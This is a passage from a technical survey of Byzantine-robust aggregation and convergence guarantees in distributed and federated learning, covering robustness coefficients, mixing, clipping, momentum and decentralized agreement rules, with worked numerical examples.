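Early guarantees for these rules depended on the data. *Combining Differential Privacy and Byzantine Resilience in Distributed SGD* (2021) restates the condition under which Blanchard and colleagues proved Krum resilient. Besides the limit on f, the variance of an honest gradient must be small compared with the squared length of the true gradient. With 20 participants, four of them Byzantine, the variance must be less than about 1/91 of the squared length. The true gradient shrinks towards zero near a stationary point, but the sampling noise usually does not, so the condition eventually fails.

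Allouah, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *Fixing by Mixing*, proposed a criterion without such a condition. An aggregation rule F is (f, κ)-robust if, for any vectors x₁, …, xₙ and every group S of n − f of them,

‖F(x₁, …, xₙ) − x̄_S‖² ≤ κ × (1/|S|) Σ_{i∈S} ‖xᵢ − x̄_S‖²,

where x̄_S is the mean of the vectors in S. The left side is the squared error if S is the honest group. The right side is κ times the variance within that group. The inequality must hold for every S because the server does not know which group is honest.

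This definition assumes nothing about the data. The vectors need not come from a common distribution or lie within any fixed distance of each other, and the attackers may choose theirs after seeing all the others. However, the criterion limits the error only relative to the honest spread. In the example with 1, 2, 3, 4 and 100, the trimmed mean gave 3, so its squared error is 0.25, which is 0.2 times the honest variance of 1.25.

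Now suppose the honest participants send 0, 0, 0 and 10, and the Byzantine one sends 0. The trimmed mean discards the 10 and one of the zeros and returns 0, while the honest mean is 2.5. The squared error is 6.25 and the honest variance is 18.75, so their ratio is 1/3. The attacker only copied an honest value, and the rule discarded the value from the one honest participant whose data were different. If the 10 were 10,000, the ratio would still be 1/3, but the result would be off by 2,500.

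Every rule with a finite κ has to make this mistake. The same five numbers could have come from four honest participants who all sent 0 and a liar who sent 10. The honest variance would then be zero, so the inequality would require the rule to output 0. Because the rule receives the same input in both cases, it must also output 0 when the participant who sent 10 is honest.

The same argument gives the best possible κ for any n and f. Let n − f participants send 0 and f send 1. Any robust rule outputs 0, since the zeros could be the honest group. But the honest group could instead be the f participants who sent 1 and n − 2f of those who sent 0. Then the honest mean is f/(n − f), the honest variance is f(n − 2f)/(n − f)², and the ratio of squared error to variance is f/(n − 2f). So κ can never be smaller than f/(n − 2f). For n = 5 and f = 1, this bound is 1/3, which the example attains.

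### How close each rule comes

With a single Byzantine participant, the trimmed mean attains this optimum. The attacker does the most damage by sending an extreme value, which the rule discards along with the honest value a at the other end. The output then differs from the honest mean M by (M − a)/(n − 2). Among n − 1 numbers, each value's squared distance from the mean is at most n − 2 times the variance. The ratio of the squared error to the honest values' variance is therefore at most 1/(n − 2), which is f/(n − 2f) for f = 1.

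The median, the geometric median and Krum can be far from optimal. In the earlier example, 51 participants send −1 and 50 send 1. If one of the 51 is Byzantine, the honest mean is 0 and the honest variance is 1. All three rules output −1, so the ratio of their squared error to the honest variance is 1, which is 99 times the best possible κ of 1/99. The trimmed mean outputs −1/99, for a ratio of about 0.0001. Allouah and colleagues use a similar example to prove that κ for the first three rules stays above a fixed positive constant however small the Byzantine fraction is.

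The table gives the values of κ that researchers have proved sufficient, with δ = f/n.

| Rule | Cost | Proved κ | For n = 20, f = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best possible | | f/(n − 2f) | 0.33 |
| Trimmed mean | dn log n | 6f/(n − 2f) × (1 + f/(n − 2f)) | 2.67 |
| Centred clipping, with an ideal radius | dn per step | 4δ/(1 − 2√(δ(1 − δ))) | 4.00 |
| Multi-Krum, m = n − f | dn² | (n − f)/(n − 2f) × ((√(n − 2f) + √(2f))/√(n − f) + f/(n − f))² | 4.43 |
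| Coordinate-wise median | dn | 4(1 + f/(n − 2f))² | 7.11 |
| Geometric median, to accuracy ε | dn + d/ε² | 4(1 + f/(n − 2f))² | 7.11 |
| Krum | dn² | (1 + √2)² × (n − f)/(n − 2f) | 7.77 |

These are upper bounds, so a rule may do better. For the trimmed mean with n = 5 and f = 1, the formula gives 2.67, eight times the true value of 1/3. Bareilles and colleagues therefore define an exact coefficient κ* for each rule, the largest ratio that any inputs and any honest group can produce. They have not computed κ* for Krum or Multi-Krum, but they have narrowed its range. With 20 participants, four of them Byzantine, κ* is between 1.29 and 7.77 for Krum and between 1.33 and 4.43 for Multi-Krum. Because these ranges overlap, they don't yet show which rule has the better worst case.

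Bareilles and colleagues describe their result as the first proof that Multi-Krum is robust. *Byzantine Machine Learning Made Easy by Resilient Averaging of Momentums* (2022) had already bounded the error of a close variant, but in terms of the largest distance between two honest vectors instead of the variance.

None of the formulas contains d. For rules that work on each coordinate separately, Allouah and colleagues proved that if the inequality holds for single numbers, it also holds for vectors, because squared errors and variances both add up over the coordinates. Some earlier bounds for the median grew with d or n. The error bound can still grow with d, however, because the honest variance is a sum over d coordinates. If each of a million coordinates has a variance of 0.01, the total is 10,000, and a rule with κ = 1 may have a squared error that large.

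κ is the coefficient that appeared in the error floor of the convergence theorem quoted earlier. A limit on the final error of training therefore also needs a limit on the honest variance, which the aggregation rule cannot supply.

### Averaging before aggregating

A rule with the same κ makes a smaller error when the honest vectors differ less. Two procedures are meant to bring the vectors closer together before aggregation.

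Bucketing, which Karimireddy and colleagues proposed, shuffles the n vectors, divides them into groups of s, and passes the mean of each group to the aggregation rule. If a bucket contains one −1 and one 1, the rule receives 0 for that bucket. The averaging adds very little computation.

However, one false vector can corrupt the mean of its bucket. With 20 participants and buckets of size s = 2, the rule receives ten means, and five attackers in different buckets can control half of them. A rule that could withstand nearly 50% Byzantine participants without bucketing therefore withstands fewer than 25% with buckets of this size.

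The benefit of bucketing also depends on the random shuffle. Suppose four honest participants send −1, −1, 1 and 1, and the server pairs them at random and averages each pair. Two of the three possible pairings match each −1 with a 1, so both means are 0. The third pairs equal values, so the means are −1 and 1, as far apart as before. Allouah and colleagues observe that for every possible shuffle, there are inputs whose variance it does not reduce, so bucketing reduces the variance only on average.

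Their alternative, nearest-neighbour mixing, is deterministic. It replaces every vector with the mean of its n − f nearest vectors, including itself, and then applies an ordinary aggregation rule. For example, if the honest numbers are 1, 2, 3 and 4, the dishonest one is 100, and f = 1, each honest number becomes 2.5 and the 100 becomes (100 + 4 + 3 + 2)/4 = 27.25. The trimmed mean of these five values is 2.5, which equals the honest mean. Finding the neighbours takes on the order of dn² operations, the same as Krum.

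When the honest inputs are 0, 0, 0 and 10 and the false input is 0, mixing turns the 10 into 2.5 and leaves the zeros unchanged, so the trimmed mean is still 0. Mixing cannot make the result reflect the 10, because mixing followed by trimming also has a finite κ.

Allouah and colleagues proved that mixing changes the coefficient of any (f, κ)-robust rule to at most

κ′ = 8f/(n − f) × (κ + 1).

A group of n − f neighbours and the honest group differ in at most f members, so their averages are close if f is small. The mixed honest vectors therefore lie close to each other, and their mean lies close to the original honest mean.

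With 1,000 participants, ten of them Byzantine, mixing reduces the median's proved κ from 4.08 to 0.41. The best possible value is still lower, about 0.01, but κ′ shrinks in proportion to f/n, unlike the median's own κ. With 20 participants, four of them Byzantine, the formula gives 16.2 for the median with mixing, more than twice the 7.11 without it. The formula gives an improvement only if f/n is below κ/(8 + 9κ), which is always less than one ninth.

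Mixing also helped in experiments with higher fractions of Byzantine participants. Allouah and colleagues trained a digit classifier with 17 participants, four of them Byzantine, on very dissimilar data. They tested five attacks, and the table shows each method's average accuracy under the attack that harmed it most.

| Rule | Alone | With bucketing | With mixing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Krum | 10.2% | 36.1% | 70.1% |
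| Geometric median | 57.9% | 39.8% | 75.3% |
| Coordinate-wise median | 19.5% | 42.8% | 75.2% |
| Trimmed mean | 27.5% | 42.8% | 79.0% |

Training without attackers reached 98.0% accuracy. Mixing raised the trimmed mean's accuracy by more than 50 points, although in theory the trimmed mean should hardly need mixing, because its κ already shrinks in proportion to f/n. Allouah and colleagues suggest that analyzing average rather than worst-case inputs might explain the discrepancy.

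Later tests show that mixing stops helping when participants' data differ too much. Wang, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Enhanced Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning Via Truncated-Quadratic Loss for Heterogeneous Data*, trained digit classifiers with 20 participants, six of them Byzantine. They sorted part of the training data by label before distributing it, so sorting a larger share made the participants' data more dissimilar. Mixing improved several rules when they sorted up to 60% of the data, but the rules combined with mixing failed above 80%. At that point honest vectors lie so far apart that the nearest neighbours of an honest vector often include Byzantine ones.

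*Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Data via Gradient Splitting* (2023) divides gradients into pieces and builds on an existing aggregation rule. It reports that, across six test settings on the image dataset ImageNet-12, splitting raised the median rule's lowest accuracy from 43.6% to 59.3% and the geometric median's from 49.5% to 59.4%.

### The bias of clipping

Wang and colleagues also studied why centred clipping settles on the wrong value, as it did when it converged to 3.75 instead of 2.5. They showed that centred clipping is equivalent to a much older method from robust statistics, which minimises the sum of Huber losses. For a vector at distance r from the estimate, the Huber loss is r²/2 if r is at most τ, and τr − τ²/2 otherwise. The slope of the loss is r up to distance τ and τ beyond it, so a step of gradient descent on the average Huber loss is exactly a clipping step.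 *From Inexact Gradients to Byzantine Robustness* makes the same connection, but calls clipping an approximation because a server that stops after a few steps has not reached the minimum.

Because the slope never returns to zero, even the most obvious outlier keeps pulling. Wang and colleagues calculated the resulting bias for a radius given by

τ² = (1 − δ)/δ × (squared distance from v to the honest mean + honest variance).

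If all outliers pull in the same direction and their share δ is not too large, the squared error is δ/(1 − 2δ) times the variance of the honest inputs. For the inputs 1, 2, 3, 4 and 100, where 100 is the outlier, clipping with this radius converges to about 3.15, and the squared error is 1/3 of that variance.

No rule can have a better worst-case ratio than f/(n − 2f), which equals the δ/(1 − 2δ) bias that Wang and colleagues present as the flaw in clipping. The better criticism is that clipping makes this error even when the outliers are easy to recognise.

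Their remedy is the truncated-quadratic loss, which is r²/2 for distances r up to τ and constant beyond that. A vector farther than τ from the current estimate does not affect the update. For the five numbers, starting from 0 with τ = 5, the estimate moves to 2, 2.4 and 2.48 and converges to 2.5, the honest mean. In their example, with ten honest points around (0, 0) and nine false ones around (10, 10), clipping drifted away from the true honest mean even when it started there, while the new rule converged towards it.

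The worst-case theory does not show this advantage, because the κ that Wang and colleagues prove for the new rule is the same as for clipping. Their theorem for the new rule also assumes that the honest vectors are independent and bounded, so it does not cover arbitrary inputs.

The rules do differ in experiments. With 20 participants, seven of them Byzantine, and half the digit data sorted by label, the lowest accuracy under six attacks was 91.5% for the new rule, 65.0% for Krum, 57.8% for the coordinate-wise median and 9.8% for the Huber method. On small colour photographs, with 25 participants, four of them Byzantine, the lowest accuracy was 68.2% for the new rule and 53.3% for the next best, the geometric median.

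The choice of attacks explains part of this lead. Wang and colleagues scaled up the inner-product attack so that its vectors were longer than honest ones, and their rule removes long vectors. Against attacks that stay within the honest spread, the Huber method did slightly better than their rule in the digit test, with 94.3% versus 91.5% under "a little is enough" and 96.0% versus 94.1% under mimic.

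The formula for τ contains the honest mean and variance, which the server does not know, and f, which operators often have to guess. *Trade-off in Estimating the Number of Byzantine Clients in Federated Learning* (2025) analyses Krum and other rules with such a guess. Wang and colleagues replace the unknown mean with the coordinate-wise median and estimate the spread with the median distance from that median. In their digit tests, these estimates worked about as well as the true values.

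The inputs 0, 0, 0, 10 and a false 0 show how much the server would learn from the true values. If the server knew that the 10 was honest, the formula would make τ about 8.7, large enough to include everyone, and both clipping and the new rule would return 2, close to the honest mean of 2.5. If the 10 was a lie, the threshold would shrink as the estimate improved, and both would return 0. A server given the ideal threshold would thus learn which participants to trust, and the proved values of κ for both rules depend on that threshold. The estimates a server can actually compute, the median and the median distance from it, are both 0. Starting from the mean of all five numbers, the new rule moves from 2 to 0.4 and then towards 0, leaving out the participant with the 10 as the trimmed mean did.

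## What convergence can be proved once differences in the data are bounded?

A robust aggregation rule has a squared error of at most κ times the variance among honest gradients, so any limit on that variance also limits the error of training. Under the strictest common assumption, all participants draw their data from the same distribution, so honest gradients differ only by chance.

### When all data come from one distribution

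Yin, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning*, analysed gradient descent with the coordinate-wise median and with the trimmed mean. Each of n participants holds N examples, all drawn independently from one distribution, and a fraction δ = f/n of the participants is Byzantine. The goal is the best model for the whole distribution, not just for the examples collected. For strongly convex losses, the trimmed mean reaches an error of the order of

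δ/√N + 1/√(nN).

This leaves out constant and logarithmic factors and the effect of the number of parameters. Yin and colleagues also showed that no algorithm can achieve a better order, however much the participants communicate.

The first term comes from the attackers. One participant's gradient, averaged over N examples, typically differs from the true gradient by about 1/√N, so a false gradient can be off by that much without standing out. If a fraction δ of the gradients are false in this way, they move the result by about δ/√N. The second term is the ordinary sampling error of nN examples.

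With 100 participants, ten of them Byzantine, and 10,000 examples each, both terms are 0.001. With a million examples each, both fall to 0.0001. Enough data per participant brings the error as close to zero as one likes, so there is no error floor here. Adding participants while keeping the Byzantine fraction the same reduces only the second term.

The median has an extra error term of order 1/N because the median of a skewed distribution differs from its mean. The distribution of an average over N examples becomes more symmetric as N grows, so this difference shrinks. With 100 participants and 100 examples each, the extra term is 0.01, as large as each of the other two error terms. With 10,000 examples each, it is 0.0001, which hardly matters.

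Besides a common distribution, these results require that the losses be smooth and the parameters stay within a bounded region. For the median, the gradient's variance and skewness must also stay below fixed limits throughout that region. Participants compute every gradient on the same N examples, so after the first round the model depends on the sampling errors that affect its next gradient. Yin and colleagues therefore bounded the gradient error at all models in the region at once.

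### One bound for every model

If participants draw from different distributions, honest gradients differ however many examples each participant has. The usual remedy is to assume that their variance never exceeds some G²:

(1/|H|) Σ_{i∈H} ‖∇Qᵢ(θ) − ∇Q(θ)‖² ≤ G² for every θ,

where H is the set of honest participants, Qᵢ is the loss of participant i and Q is the average honest loss.

Karimireddy and colleagues proved that, under this assumption alone, no algorithm can guarantee a squared gradient smaller than the order of δG². To see why, suppose n − f participants report the loss θ²/2 and the other f report (θ − D)²/2. If those f are lying, the best model is 0. If f of the others are lying, the best model is fD/(n − f). Any answer is at least half that distance from one of these two models, so in the case where that model is best, its excess loss is at least f²D²/(8(n − f)²).

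In the second case, the honest gradients have variance f(n − 2f)D²/(n − f)² at every θ. If we write G² for this variance, the unavoidable excess loss is fG²/(8(n − 2f)). The earlier example with three participants and minima at 0, 0 and 10 has n = 3, f = 1 and D = 10, so G² = 25 and the excess loss is 3.125, as we found before.

All the losses in this example have the same curvature, so their gradients differ by the same amount at every θ. With different curvatures, the uniform bound can fail even in a tiny regression problem. Allouah and colleagues give an example with two honest participants and a model that predicts θ times the input. Participant 1 has input 1 and target 0, so its squared-error loss is θ²/2. Participant 2 has input 0 and target 1, so its loss is always ½. Their gradients are θ and 0, so the variance is θ²/4, which exceeds any fixed G² when θ is large enough.

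One could keep θ within a bounded region, as Yin and colleagues do, but G² would then have to bound the differences at every model in the region, including the worst. The resulting floor could be much higher than one based only on the differences near the best model.

### Letting the differences grow with the gradient

Allouah and colleagues instead use (G,B)-dissimilarity, an assumption already common in work on distributed training without attackers:

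(1/|H|) Σ_{i∈H} ‖∇Qᵢ(θ) − ∇Q(θ)‖² ≤ G² + B²‖∇Q(θ)‖² for every θ.

In the regression example, the mean gradient is θ/2. Its square equals the variance, so the condition holds with G = 0 and B = 1.

At a minimum of the average honest loss, the mean gradient is zero, so G² must be at least the variance of the honest gradients there. B allows for additional differences farther away, where they matter less because the mean gradient is also large. Setting B to zero gives the uniform bound.

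The same data can satisfy the condition with several pairs of G and B, since a larger B may permit a smaller G. A guarantee therefore depends on which pair the operator can justify. Under a uniform bound, the guarantee holds even when almost half of the participants are attackers, but G may have to be so large that the guarantee is useless.

### A breakdown point below one half

Allowing B to be positive lowers the number of attackers that an algorithm can withstand. Suppose Q is smooth and strongly convex with constant μ, and G is above zero. Allouah and colleagues proved that no algorithm can guarantee any finite error for all losses satisfying (G,B)-dissimilarity unless

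f/n < 1/(2 + B²).

Even below this breakdown point, the guaranteed excess loss cannot be smaller than

fG² / (8μ(n − (2 + B²)f)).

With B = 0, these are the old limit of one half and the floor derived above for losses of equal curvature.

The proof uses quadratic losses with very different curvatures. Take four participants, one of them Byzantine, and B² = 2, so that the breakdown point is exactly one quarter. They report these losses:

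- Participant 1: 1.5(θ − 100)²
- Participants 2 and 3: θ²/20,000
- Participant 4: 1.5θ²

If participant 4 is lying, the best model is about 99.99, because the losses of participants 2 and 3 are nearly flat and participant 1's loss almost entirely determines the result. If participant 1 is lying, the best model is 0. Any answer is about 50 or more away from one of these two values, which means an excess loss of about 1,250 or more.

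Both possible honest groups satisfy the condition with G² = 1 and B² = 2. At 99.99, participant 1's gradient is about −0.02 and participants 2 and 3 have gradients of about 0.01, so they nearly agree. Farther away, participant 1 has a large gradient g and the other two have gradients near zero. The variance is then about 2g²/9, which B² = 2 allows because it is twice the squared mean gradient, g²/9.

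The attacker can now move the false minimum farther away without violating the condition, so no finite bound on the excess loss covers every such case. For example, if 1,000 replaces 100 and the flat loss is θ²/2,000,000, the condition still holds with G² = 1 and B² = 2, but the unavoidable excess loss is about 125,000.

In the general construction, f honest participants have steep losses and the other n − 2f have nearly flat ones. The variance of their gradients is about (n − 2f)/f times the squared mean. If B² is at least that large, or equivalently f/n ≥ 1/(2 + B²), the flat losses can be arbitrarily flat and the two right answers arbitrarily far apart. For a smaller B², the condition limits how flat these losses can be, and the remaining ambiguity between the two answers gives the error floor.

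The breakdown point is a worst case over all losses that satisfy (G,B)-dissimilarity. Training on a particular data set with B² = 2 may still succeed when a third of the participants are Byzantine, but the condition alone cannot guarantee this. When G = 0, convex honest losses have 2f-redundancy whenever f/n is below the breakdown point, so exact recovery is possible.

### Why gradient descent reaches a floor

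Let R be the gradient that a robust aggregation rule returns in one round, and let the learning rate be 1/L, where L is the smoothness constant of Q. The next model is θ′ = θ − R/L. Smoothness implies that

Q(θ′) ≤ Q(θ) − (1/L)⟨∇Q(θ), R⟩ + (1/(2L))‖R‖².

The inner product equals half of ‖∇Q(θ)‖² + ‖R‖² − ‖R − ∇Q(θ)‖². Substituting this cancels the ‖R‖² terms and leaves

Q(θ′) ≤ Q(θ) − (1/(2L))‖∇Q(θ)‖² + (1/(2L))‖R − ∇Q(θ)‖².

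The last term contains the rule's squared error, which is at most κ times the honest variance and therefore at most κG² + κB²‖∇Q(θ)‖². So

Q(θ′) ≤ Q(θ) − (1/(2L)) × ((1 − κB²)‖∇Q(θ)‖² − κG²).

If κB² is below 1, the loss must fall whenever the squared gradient exceeds κG²/(1 − κB²). That level is the floor, because below it the aggregation error may cancel the progress. If κB² is 1 or more, the error bound grows at least as fast as the squared gradient, and the inequality never guarantees progress.

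Summing the inequality over T rounds bounds the average squared gradient by the floor plus a term that shrinks like 1/T, without assuming convexity. Under the PL condition, which requires a steep slope wherever the loss is far from its minimum, each round multiplies the gap Q(θ) − Q* by 1 − (μ/L)(1 − κB²) and adds an error of at most κG²/(2L). These two effects balance when the gap equals κG²/(2μ(1 − κB²)), the floor in the theorem quoted at the start.

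The best possible κ is f/(n − 2f), for which the condition κB² < 1 becomes f/n < 1/(2 + B²). Gradient descent with a rule that achieves this κ would work up to the breakdown point, and its floor would be exactly four times the lower bound. The table gives both limits for 20 participants and B² = 2, as multiples of G².

| Byzantine participants | Best possible κ | No algorithm can guarantee a squared gradient below | Floor of robust gradient descent at that κ |
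|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.056 | 0.016 | 0.063 |
| 2 | 0.125 | 0.042 | 0.167 |
| 3 | 0.214 | 0.094 | 0.375 |
| 4 | 0.333 | 0.25 | 1 |
| 5 | 0.5 | no finite guarantee | no finite guarantee |

The fifth attacker makes such a difference only because B is positive. With B = 0, the floor for five attackers would be 0.5G².

Attackers can also slow training down. With four attackers, 1 − κB² is 1/3, so under PL the bound requires about three times as many rounds as with B = 0. Allouah and colleagues left open whether this slowdown is unavoidable or comes from their proof.

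Known rules do not match the whole table. The trimmed mean attains the best κ for one attacker, but for two the proved value is 0.84, so κB² is about 1.7 and the theorem gives no guarantee. *From Inexact Gradients to Byzantine Robustness* lists κ = 2f/(n − 3f) for a rule based on the Huber loss. That covers two attackers, with a floor of about 0.67G², but not three, where κB² is 1.09, just over the limit of 1. For B² = 2 and 20 participants, these proofs therefore cover at most two attackers, while the lower bound permits four.

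### How large B can be

Allouah and colleagues derived values of G and B for convex losses. Let each honest loss be convex and smooth with a constant of at most L_max, and let Q satisfy PL with constant μ. Then (G,B)-dissimilarity holds with

G² = 2 × the mean squared honest gradient at the best model, and B² = 2L_max/μ − 1.

The proof splits each honest gradient into its value at the best model and the change since then. The squared length of a sum is at most twice the sum of the squared lengths, which gives the 2 in both formulas. For a convex, smooth loss, the squared change is at most 2L_max times the height of the loss above its tangent at the best model. The tangents' slopes cancel when averaged over the honest participants, so the mean squared change is at most 2L_max(Q(θ) − Q*), which PL bounds by (L_max/μ)‖∇Q(θ)‖². The variance is the mean squared length minus the squared length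 of the mean gradient, and this subtraction gives the −1.

If L_max/μ is 10, B² is 19, and the guarantee holds only if fewer than one in 21 participants are attackers, so even one attacker among 20 is too many. *From Inexact Gradients to Byzantine Robustness* uses a slightly smaller worst-case value for B², 2(L/μ − 1), where L is the largest smoothness constant. This gives B² = 18 and requires fewer than one attacker in 20, so one among 20 is still too many.

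The formula often gives a larger B² than necessary. In the regression example with two participants, L_max is 1 and μ is ½, so the formula gives B² = 3, although B² = 1 is enough. Using 3 instead of 1 lowers the calculated breakdown point from one third to one fifth.

An operator may get a smaller B² by using how much the curvatures differ instead of how large they are. The same 2026 paper shows that if the second-derivative matrices of any two convex honest losses differ by at most Δ at every θ, and Q is strongly convex, then B² = 2Δ²/μ² is enough. With Δ = μ, this gives B² = 2 and a breakdown point of one quarter, whether L/μ is 10 or 1,000. But when Δ is much larger than μ, the square can make this B² larger than the one based on the size of the curvatures. Neither formula covers neural networks in general, because their losses are not convex.

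### Experiments near the breakdown point

In 2023, Allouah and colleagues tested the theory by training a digit classifier with ten honest participants, each holding images of a single digit, and between one and nine Byzantine participants that flipped the sign of the gradient. The classifier was a logistic regression, which has no hidden layers, and they trained it for 500 rounds. They combined nearest-neighbour mixing with the trimmed mean, Krum, the coordinate-wise median and the geometric median.

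All four combinations failed once more than a quarter of the participants were Byzantine, far short of one half. A breakdown point of one quarter would correspond to B² = 2, but the experiment does not establish that value, because another algorithm might have tolerated more attackers and a better attack might have made these four fail with fewer.

They also ran a linear regression with seven honest and three Byzantine participants, in which each honest participant held one data point. No uniform bound G exists for such a problem in general, but mixing with the trimmed mean still converged under four standard attacks. Unlike a uniform bound, (G,B)-dissimilarity can explain this kind of result.

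A larger version of the experiment compared the final loss with the theoretical bound. It had 20 honest participants with one data point each and between one and 19 Byzantine participants, and it ran for 40,000 rounds. When few participants were Byzantine, the bound predicted the loss fairly well. When more than a quarter were, the bound exceeded the loss of the untrained model, so it no longer guaranteed that training reduced the loss. Allouah and colleagues attribute the gap to the constants in their proof, because the measured and predicted curves had similar shapes on a logarithmic scale.

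The plotted bound was also not a strict guarantee, because its κ was the largest ratio of squared error to honest variance seen in the experiments, and an untested attack could produce a larger ratio.

*From Inexact Gradients to Byzantine Robustness* reports a similar pattern in more recent tests on digit classifiers. Final losses rose with the number of attackers and the heterogeneity of the data, and training failed at a smaller fraction of attackers when the data were more heterogeneous.

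### Sampling noise and momentum

The derivation above assumes exact gradients. Estimating gradients from small random batches adds noise, which increases the variance among the honest participants' gradients. If the noise has variance σ² = 9 and κ is 1/3, the aggregation rule's squared error can be about 3 in every round, even when all honest participants have identical data.

Momentum reduces this noise by averaging over time. Each participant keeps a running average m of its own gradients and sends that average instead of the latest gradient g:

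new m = β × old m + (1 − β) × g.

If the noise is independent from round to round, its variance in m settles at (1 − β)/(1 + β) times σ². With β = 0.9 this is about σ²/19, so the squared error of 3 falls to about 0.16. The lower variance also makes attacks such as "a little is enough" less harmful, because false updates must stay within a narrower spread to avoid detection. However, m lags behind the current gradient because it contains gradients computed at older models. Theorems therefore require a balance between β and the learning rate.

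Momentum averages over time, which does not remove heterogeneity, so Allouah and colleagues combined it with nearest-neighbour mixing. In their experiments, mixing estimated the average of the honest vectors more accurately than bucketing did throughout training, with error measured relative to the spread of those vectors.

Momentum also makes the assumption about identities more important, because the server must link each participant's messages across rounds and the same participants must remain honest. *From Inexact Gradients to Byzantine Robustness* notes that training with exact gradients does not require this link, but reaching the smallest possible error with noisy gradients does. Momentum relaxes the assumption of exact gradients, but the convergence bounds available for noisy gradients in 2023 still relied on a uniform G.

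### Faster training with inexact gradients

Newer proofs separate the attackers from the optimisation method. *From Inexact Gradients to Byzantine Robustness* treats the aggregated gradient as any other approximate gradient, whose squared error is at most

κG² + κB²‖∇Q(θ)‖².

The first term is an absolute error and the second a relative error. The analysis depends on nothing else about the attack, so theorems from other parts of optimisation about approximate gradients apply directly. For ordinary gradient descent, one of these theorems gives an error floor of the best possible order.

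Accelerated methods reach the floor in fewer rounds. Gradient descent needs a number of rounds proportional to L/μ, while accelerated methods need about √(L/μ). For L/μ = 100, that is 10 rounds instead of 100, up to constants and a factor that depends on the desired accuracy. The paper's method keeps two sequences of models, computes a gradient at a mixture of them, takes a step, and then computes a second gradient at the new point to correct the other sequence. Each iteration therefore needs two exchanges with the participants.

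The accelerated method is faster than gradient descent but less robust. Its error floor is still of order κG²/μ, but the relative error κB² must be at most of order √(μ/L), whereas gradient descent only needs it to be below 1. With the worst-case B² and a rule whose κ is close to the best, gradient descent tolerates a Byzantine fraction of order μ/L, and the accelerated method tolerates one of order (μ/L)^1.5. For L/μ = 100, ignoring constants, gradient descent tolerates one attacker in 100 and the accelerated method one in 1,000. Most earlier proofs of acceleration that allowed any relative error guaranteed convergence only with one attacker in 10,000 or fewer.

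The paper also describes a method for a server that can approximate the honest loss, using a small data set of its own or a participant it trusts. The server does more computing between exchanges, and the number of rounds is proportional to Δ/μ instead of L/μ. Here Δ measures how much the curvature of the approximation differs from that of Q, and it can be far smaller than L if honest participants have many examples from the same distribution. In the paper's tests, this method tolerated about as many attackers as gradient descent, while the accelerated methods tolerated fewer.

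These theorems still assume (G,B)-dissimilarity and require Q to be strongly convex. They also assume that honest participants compute exact gradients, so the faster rates may not hold for training with small batches.

### Noise with extreme values

Momentum helps when the noise has a finite variance. With heavy-tailed noise, very large values occur so often that the variance may be infinite, and the calculation for β = 0.9 no longer applies. Tao, Zhang and colleagues, in *Byzantine-Resilient Federated Learning under Heterogeneity and Heavy Tails*, measured the effect on existing defences with a classifier for small colour photographs. Changing the noise from light-tailed to heavy-tailed lowered the accuracy of mixing with Krum from 56.5% to 46.9%, with the trimmed mean from 48.2% to 40.3%, and with the geometric median from 46.4% to 39.1%.

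They propose two changes to momentum training. Each honest participant shortens any gradient longer than a threshold before adding it to its running average. The server then aggregates the averages and takes a step of fixed length in the resulting direction, so a single huge gradient can neither dominate an average nor cause a huge step. For a step of length η, the loss changes by at most

−η‖∇Q(θ)‖ + 2η × (aggregated vector's error) + Lη²/2.

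With short steps, the loss therefore falls as long as the gradient is more than twice as long as the error.

The theorem requires a finite average of ‖g‖^h for some h above 1 and at most 2, rather than a finite variance. A smaller h allows more extreme noise. With high probability, the average gradient length over T rounds is at most a floor of order √κ × G plus a term that shrinks like T^(−(h−1)/(3h−2)), up to logarithmic factors. With h = 2 the exponent is −1/4, so halving this term takes 16 times as many rounds. It takes 32 times as many with h = 1.5 and 256 times as many with h = 1.2.

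The guarantee holds with high probability for a single run, whereas earlier theorems bounded the average over possible runs. This is useful for an operator who can train a large model only once. However, the stronger guarantee has a larger noise term, which depends on 1/n + √δ instead of the 1/n + δ of earlier results. With 100 participants, ten of them Byzantine, 1/n + √δ is about 0.33 and 1/n + δ is 0.11. The floor has the best possible order when κ is proportional to δ, as it is with mixing and δ well below one half.

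Tao and colleagues make weaker assumptions about noise but strong ones about heterogeneity. They assume a uniform G, without a B that would let differences grow. They also require the average of ‖g‖^h to stay below the same limit at every θ. This bounds the true gradients too, and by itself implies some uniform G. The regression example with gradients θ and 0 violates both assumptions, even without noise or attackers.

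## Which networks allow honest participants to agree without a server?

The convergence theorems above rely on a server that every participant can reach. Without one, each honest participant trains its own model, and these models must end up nearly equal for the group to have trained one model. The basic theorems about agreement cover any starting values, so they need no assumption about the participants' data, but they do require a network with enough links in the right places.

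In much of this theory, each participant holds a single number. *Iterative Approximate Byzantine Consensus in Arbitrary Directed Graphs* (Vaidya, Tseng and Liang, 2012) defines approximate agreement by two conditions. The honest participants' values must approach one another over the rounds, and they must never leave the range of the honest starting values. Without the second condition, participants could satisfy the definition by all outputting 0. The paper assumes synchronous rounds and links that reveal who sent each message.

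### Why even a complete network needs n above 3f

Suppose three participants, A, B and C, can all reach each other. A starts at 0, B starts at 1, and C is Byzantine. C tells A that its value is 0 and tells B that its value is 1.

A now knows of the values 0, 0 and 1. If B is the liar, both honest participants started at 0, so A has to stay at 0. B knows of the values 1, 1 and 0 and has to stay at 1 for the same reason, so the two honest participants never agree.

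The honest participants cannot solve this by telling each other what they heard. If B reports that C claimed to be at 1, A cannot tell whether C gave two different answers or B is lying. The same argument works if a group of f participants replaces each of the three, so agreement is impossible with 3f participants if f of them are Byzantine. With 20 participants, the network can tolerate at most six attackers, compared with nine when there is a trusted server.

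C's attack depends on sending different messages to A and B. If C has to broadcast, so that both receive the same value, A and B can agree using a simple trimming rule.

### Trimming the neighbours' values

*A Survey of Graph-Theoretic Approaches for Analyzing the Resilience of Networked Control Systems* (Pirani, Mitra and Sundaram, 2022) describes the rule, called W-MSR (weighted mean-subsequence-reduced). In each round, a participant discards the f highest of the neighbours' values above its own, or all the values above its own if there are fewer than f. It does the same with the lowest of the values below its own. It then replaces its value with a weighted average of its own value and the remaining ones.

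Suppose a participant has the value 5, its neighbours send 1, 4, 6 and 100, and f = 1. It discards 1 and 100 and takes the equally weighted average of 4, 5 and 6, which is 5. A plain average of all five values would be 23.2. A participant with the value 0 and the same neighbours would discard only the 100, because no neighbour sent a value below its own, and would move to 2.75.

As with the trimmed mean, a participant keeps a false value only if it lies between two honest ones, one of which may be the participant's own. Replacing the false value with extra weight on those two could give the same average, so false values cannot push the average outside the range of honest values.

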